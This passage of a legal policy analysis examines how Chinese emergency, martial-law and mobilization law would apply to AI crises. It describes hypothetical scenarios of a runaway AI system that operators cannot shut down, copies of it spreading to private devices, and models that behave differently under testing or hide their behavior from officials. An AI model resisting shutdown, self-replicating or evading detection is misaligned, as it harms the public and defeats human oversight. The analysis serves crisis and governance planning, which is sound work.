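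Showing that ordinary measures were inadequate would be harder. Engineers could disconnect infected control systems and run parts of the grid by hand. The State Council could take emergency economic measures, such as getting cash to shops and banks. Troops could deliver generators and guard substations, because Article 24 already lets the armed forces join an emergency response on the orders of the State Council and the Central Military Commission. If these steps restored most services within days, the test would not be met. A declaration would become plausible if the AI agents adapted and brought the grid down again as fast as engineers restored it.

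Even then, the province would mainly lack spare parts, clean software and engineers, which a declaration would not provide. The State Council could still declare a state of emergency, because several cities are only part of a province.

### A system that nobody can shut down

The runaway system comes closest to meeting all of Article 103's requirements. One objection is that even if operators cannot switch off the software, officials can cut the electricity to the machines it runs on. On that view, ordinary law would always provide a way to stop a runaway program, so the test could never be met.

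The objection fails because Article 10 requires measures to be proportionate to the harm. Cutting power to a few data centers might be proportionate, but cutting it to whole regions would also stop hospitals and water pumps, and could easily do more damage than the AI system. A measure that Article 10 forbids should not count as an available ordinary measure. On this reading, officials could declare a state of emergency once only disproportionate measures were left. No official source confirms this reading, but without it Article 103 would be useless against any danger that depends on electricity.

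Officials would also need to know whether their measures were working. Article 103 does not assign a technical body to determine that ordinary measures have failed, and much of the evidence would come from the developer. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in real use. If officials could no longer detect any activity from the system, they might not be able to tell whether they had stopped it.

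The rioting would also make martial law available. Because the grounds would be the rioting rather than the software, the State Council could impose it in the worst-hit cities while the rest of the country stayed under ordinary emergency response. A nationwide state of emergency would require a decision by the Standing Committee.

### An attack by a foreign state

The test in Article 103 does not depend on who caused an incident. If investigators blamed a foreign government for the blackout, that would not change whether ordinary measures were adequate. But it would make mobilization a much more natural choice, because the attack would plainly threaten national security. If the attacks continued, leaders would be more likely to order partial mobilization than to declare a state of emergency. If there were only one attack and engineers repaired the damage within a week, leaders would probably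 do neither.

A state of war is much less likely. In an AI crisis, it would require an "armed attack" under the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), which does not settle whether a cyberattack counts. A cyberattack that killed many people might count, but it would be hard to call a payments failure an armed attack.

It could be difficult to attribute an AI system's actions to a state if the system had acted partly on its own. In the Tsinghua CISS glossary, the military law scholar Li Qiang suggests borrowing two tests that international law applies to armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds or equips the group and also organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the specific acts.

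Suppose a foreign intelligence agency releases an AI agent to map a power grid, and the agent shuts the grid down without being told to. The agency planned the operation, so it arguably had overall control, but it did not have effective control of the shutdown because it never ordered one. If criminals had used an American company's model instead, the US government would have had neither kind of control. Leaders could easily overlook this distinction in a crisis, since China's state security minister has already named American models as a danger to critical infrastructure. The mobilization law does not require either test, so leaders could mobilize before they knew who was responsible.

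### Accident or attack?

Officials could classify the blackout as an accident disaster, because the 2025 national plan treats cybersecurity incidents that way, or as a social safety incident, because a deliberate attack also looks like one. Their choice would affect both the test for a state of emergency and the ordinary powers available.

An attack can justify a state of emergency even though Article 3 of the Emergency Response Law does not grade social safety incidents. Reading that omission to exclude every attack, however many people it kills, would conflict with Article 103, which protects national security and social order. Other laws and State Council rules on grading also override Article 3, as the final text in Wei's comparison shows, so the separate grading rules mentioned in the national plan can fill the gap. The main effect of the omission is to give officials more discretion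 over attacks, because the statute lists no factors for grading them.

The difference in powers may matter more. After an accident, Article 73 lets the government restrict movement and require people with special expertise to provide services. Article 74, which covers social safety incidents, mentions neither power. Its final, general clause allows only other measures that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council have provided for.

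Officials facing an AI-driven attack would therefore have good reason to call the power failure an accident and treat any unrest as a separate social safety incident. The law seems to allow this, since it recognizes that one incident can cause another.

### Where an AI crisis takes place

The Constitution divides the power to declare a state of emergency by territory, which works well for a flood or a riot. In an AI crisis, the victims, the computers and the engineers may be in different provinces. Suppose the blackout affects three cities in Guangdong, the AI agents run on servers in Guizhou, and the company that built them is in Beijing. The State Council could declare a state of emergency in the three cities, but the extraordinary measures taken there would not apply to the servers or the company.

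The State Council could in theory declare a state of emergency in several areas at once, such as every district with a large data center. Article 89(16) of the Constitution lets it act in "parts of provinces", and its wording does not limit it to one province at a time. The 1989 order for eight districts of Beijing is a partial precedent.

The further the State Council took this approach, the weaker its legal position would be. Listing most of the country's computing capacity would amount to declaring a national state of emergency, a decision the Constitution gives to the Standing Committee. The approach is easier to defend if it covers a few sites for a short time while the committee prepares to meet.

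Ordinary powers do not have this problem. Under Article 18 of the Emergency Response Law, an incident that crosses local boundaries is handled by the next government up that covers all the affected areas. Article 110 of the Constitution makes every local government subordinate to the State Council. The State Council could therefore have Guangdong, Guizhou and Beijing each use their ordinary powers on the same day. This gives the State Council a strong practical reason to stay with ordinary emergency response.

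A national declaration would probably not by itself extend emergency powers to data centers in Hong Kong, because the Basic Law has its own emergency clause. None of these regimes applies to servers abroad. Article 104 of the Emergency Response Law covers overseas incidents that harm Chinese citizens or organizations, but it only directs the foreign ministry and other authorities to respond under existing rules.

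### How quickly the Standing Committee could act

For a crisis that covers a whole province or more, the NPC Standing Committee has to meet. Its leaders, who form the Council of Chairpersons, set the date. The *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) allow emergency meetings when there is a "special need".

For an emergency meeting, sponsors do not have to submit bills ten days in advance, and members can receive shorter notice than usual. The current rules do not specify the normal notice period, but an earlier version, the *Rules of Procedure for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2016), set it at seven days.

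More than half of the NPC Standing Committee's members must attend a session. NPC Observer's *FAQs* puts the membership at around 170, so a quorum is roughly 86. The Council of Chairpersons can let members attend by video in special circumstances.

A session in July 2023 is the best guide to the speed of this process. The Council of Chairpersons met on Monday, July 24, and called a session for the next day, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature to convene session on Tuesday* (2023). Changhao (2023), in *NPC Observer Monthly*, described it as an emergency session. The committee replaced the foreign minister and the central bank governor and reviewed a draft amendment to the Criminal Law. By 7:09 on Tuesday evening, less than two days after the process began, Xinhua's *China's top legislature holds session, foreign minister, central bank governor appointed* (2023) was reporting that Xi Jinping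 had signed the order to put the personnel changes into effect.

Changing two officials required no new rules. In an AI crisis, the Standing Committee would probably also have to approve extraordinary measures, though it could now do so at the same session. Writing the measures would take the most time. The committee might finish in a day or two if a draft were ready, but would probably take longer if it had to start from nothing.

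The other routes are faster:

- Local governments can start an ordinary response immediately.
- The State Council can approve network restrictions in specified regions within hours.
- The State Council and the Central Military Commission can use the mobilization law's urgent procedure.
- The State Council could declare a state of emergency in part of a province as soon as the premier had convened a meeting.

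The last route is of limited use because officials would often still have to wait for the Standing Committee to approve extraordinary measures.

A nationwide network failure could also stop the committee from meeting. Members outside Beijing might be unable to travel or join by video, and the Constitution names no substitute if the committee cannot reach a quorum.

The rules do little to help committee members review a declaration by the State Council. Ten members can jointly submit a proposal, but the Council of Chairpersons decides whether to put it on the agenda, and only the leadership can call a meeting. The Council of Chairpersons can also temporarily keep agenda items secret. NPC Observer's *Building Capacity Through Procedure* (2022) found that since mid-2020 the committee had kept several bills secret until shortly before it adopted them, or even until afterwards. In an AI crisis,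 the public might not know that the committee was considering a state of emergency until the president declared one.

### What a declaration would add

The table compares ordinary powers with what a declaration could add. Almost everything in the last column would require new rules from the Standing Committee.

| Measure | What ordinary law allows | What a declaration could add |
|---|---|---|
| Closing data centers | Banning equipment and closing sites after an accident; controlling facilities and electricity after an attack (Emergency Response Law, Arts. 73–74) | Little, except perhaps closing centers with no link to the incident |
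| Cutting networks | Restrictions in specified regions, with State Council approval (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60) | Clear authority for a nationwide shutdown |
| Requisitioning computing capacity | Taking equipment and facilities, with compensation (Emergency Response Law, Arts. 12, 76) | Clear authority over cloud services, software and models |
| Compelling engineers to work | Requiring specialists to provide services after an accident (Emergency Response Law, Art. 73) | The same duty after an attack, with stronger penalties |
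| Restricting movement | Limits on movement and closed management after an accident; closing roads and sites after an attack (Emergency Response Law, Arts. 73–74) | Wider restrictions after an attack, and possibly longer detention |

A declaration would add least to the power to close data centers, which is probably the most important one in a loss-of-control crisis.

The law is less clear about computing capacity. A server is clearly equipment, so officials can requisition it. They might instead want a cloud company to keep running its own servers and give the government access, for example to run defensive AI models. Article 76 lets them require services from organizations that provide "medical, transport and other public services" (医疗、交通等公共服务), but it is unclear whether cloud computing counts as such a service. Investigators might also want a copy of the runaway model. Article 83 lets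 governments demand information they need for the response, unless another law provides otherwise, and a model's parameters could plausibly count as information.

Officials have only a weak power to make engineers work. If someone refuses, officials must order them to comply under Article 98, and can impose administrative penalties only if the refusal has serious consequences. Declaring a state of emergency would help without any new rules, because it would remove doubt about whether officials can use the public security offense of disobeying government orders in a "state of emergency". Police could then detain people for up to ten days for refusing lawful orders. But detaining one of the few engineers who understood the AI system would do little to help stop it.

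Restrictions on movement would do little against software, though they might help to control rioting. Officials who wanted to hold people for longer than usual would be constrained by Article 37 of the Constitution, which bans unlawful detention and requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. No clause in the Constitution suspends this right during a state of emergency. By contrast, Article 4 of the NPC Standing Committee's martial law statute expressly allows special rules on constitutional rights in the area under martial law.

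The clearest gap in ordinary law concerns private devices. If a runaway AI system left copies of itself on millions of phones and home computers, officials might want to search every device and delete the copies remotely. Article 40 of the Constitution lets only the police and prosecutors examine private correspondence, for national security or criminal investigation and under procedures set by law. The internet regulator and phone companies do not have that power. A search on this scale would need a new legal basis, which could come from special rules for a state of emergency or from an ordinary law amended by the Standing Committee.

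### Would leaders declare one?

The pandemic suggests that ordinary law would be enough. If leaders could use it to confine the residents of Wuhan and Shanghai to their homes, they could probably use it to close data centers. An AI crisis might even require less legal power. COVID-19 controls depended on the cooperation of hundreds of millions of people, while most large-scale computing depends on a limited number of data centers, telecommunications companies and electricity suppliers. The state can give orders to all of these under ordinary law, and the Party can put pressure on their managers. Control over these companies would be much less useful if the AI system could run on private devices.

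But the pandemic is an imperfect precedent. Officials had weeks to adjust their measures and could see from case numbers whether the measures were working. If an AI system hid or changed its behavior, leaders might lose confidence in ordinary measures much sooner.

One of the three main arguments for a declaration is that some restrictions on rights, such as mass searches of private devices, would have no clear basis in ordinary law. This is legally correct, but it probably would not persuade the leadership. During COVID-19, local authorities often went further than the law allowed, and the legislature supplied a clearer legal basis afterwards.

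Declaring a state of emergency could also reassure foreign governments. If China suddenly cut its international network links and put troops on the streets, other countries might suspect that it was preparing for war. Stating a technical cause in the declaration would give them a less alarming explanation, whereas mobilization would probably increase their suspicion. At home, a declaration would show companies and the public how serious the situation was. But leaders could give foreign governments the same explanation privately, and might fear that a public declaration would cause panic or reveal weakness to an attacker.

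Past practice best supports the argument that the government would need a declaration to use the army to keep public order. Troops can already help with rescue and repairs, but it is much less clear that ordinary law lets them police a city for weeks. Both declarations of martial law in 1989 came when the government wanted soldiers to control large numbers of people. A declaration in an AI crisis may therefore depend more on how the public reacts than on what the AI system does. If unrest were the main reason, leaders might well prefer martial law, which already has its own list of powers.
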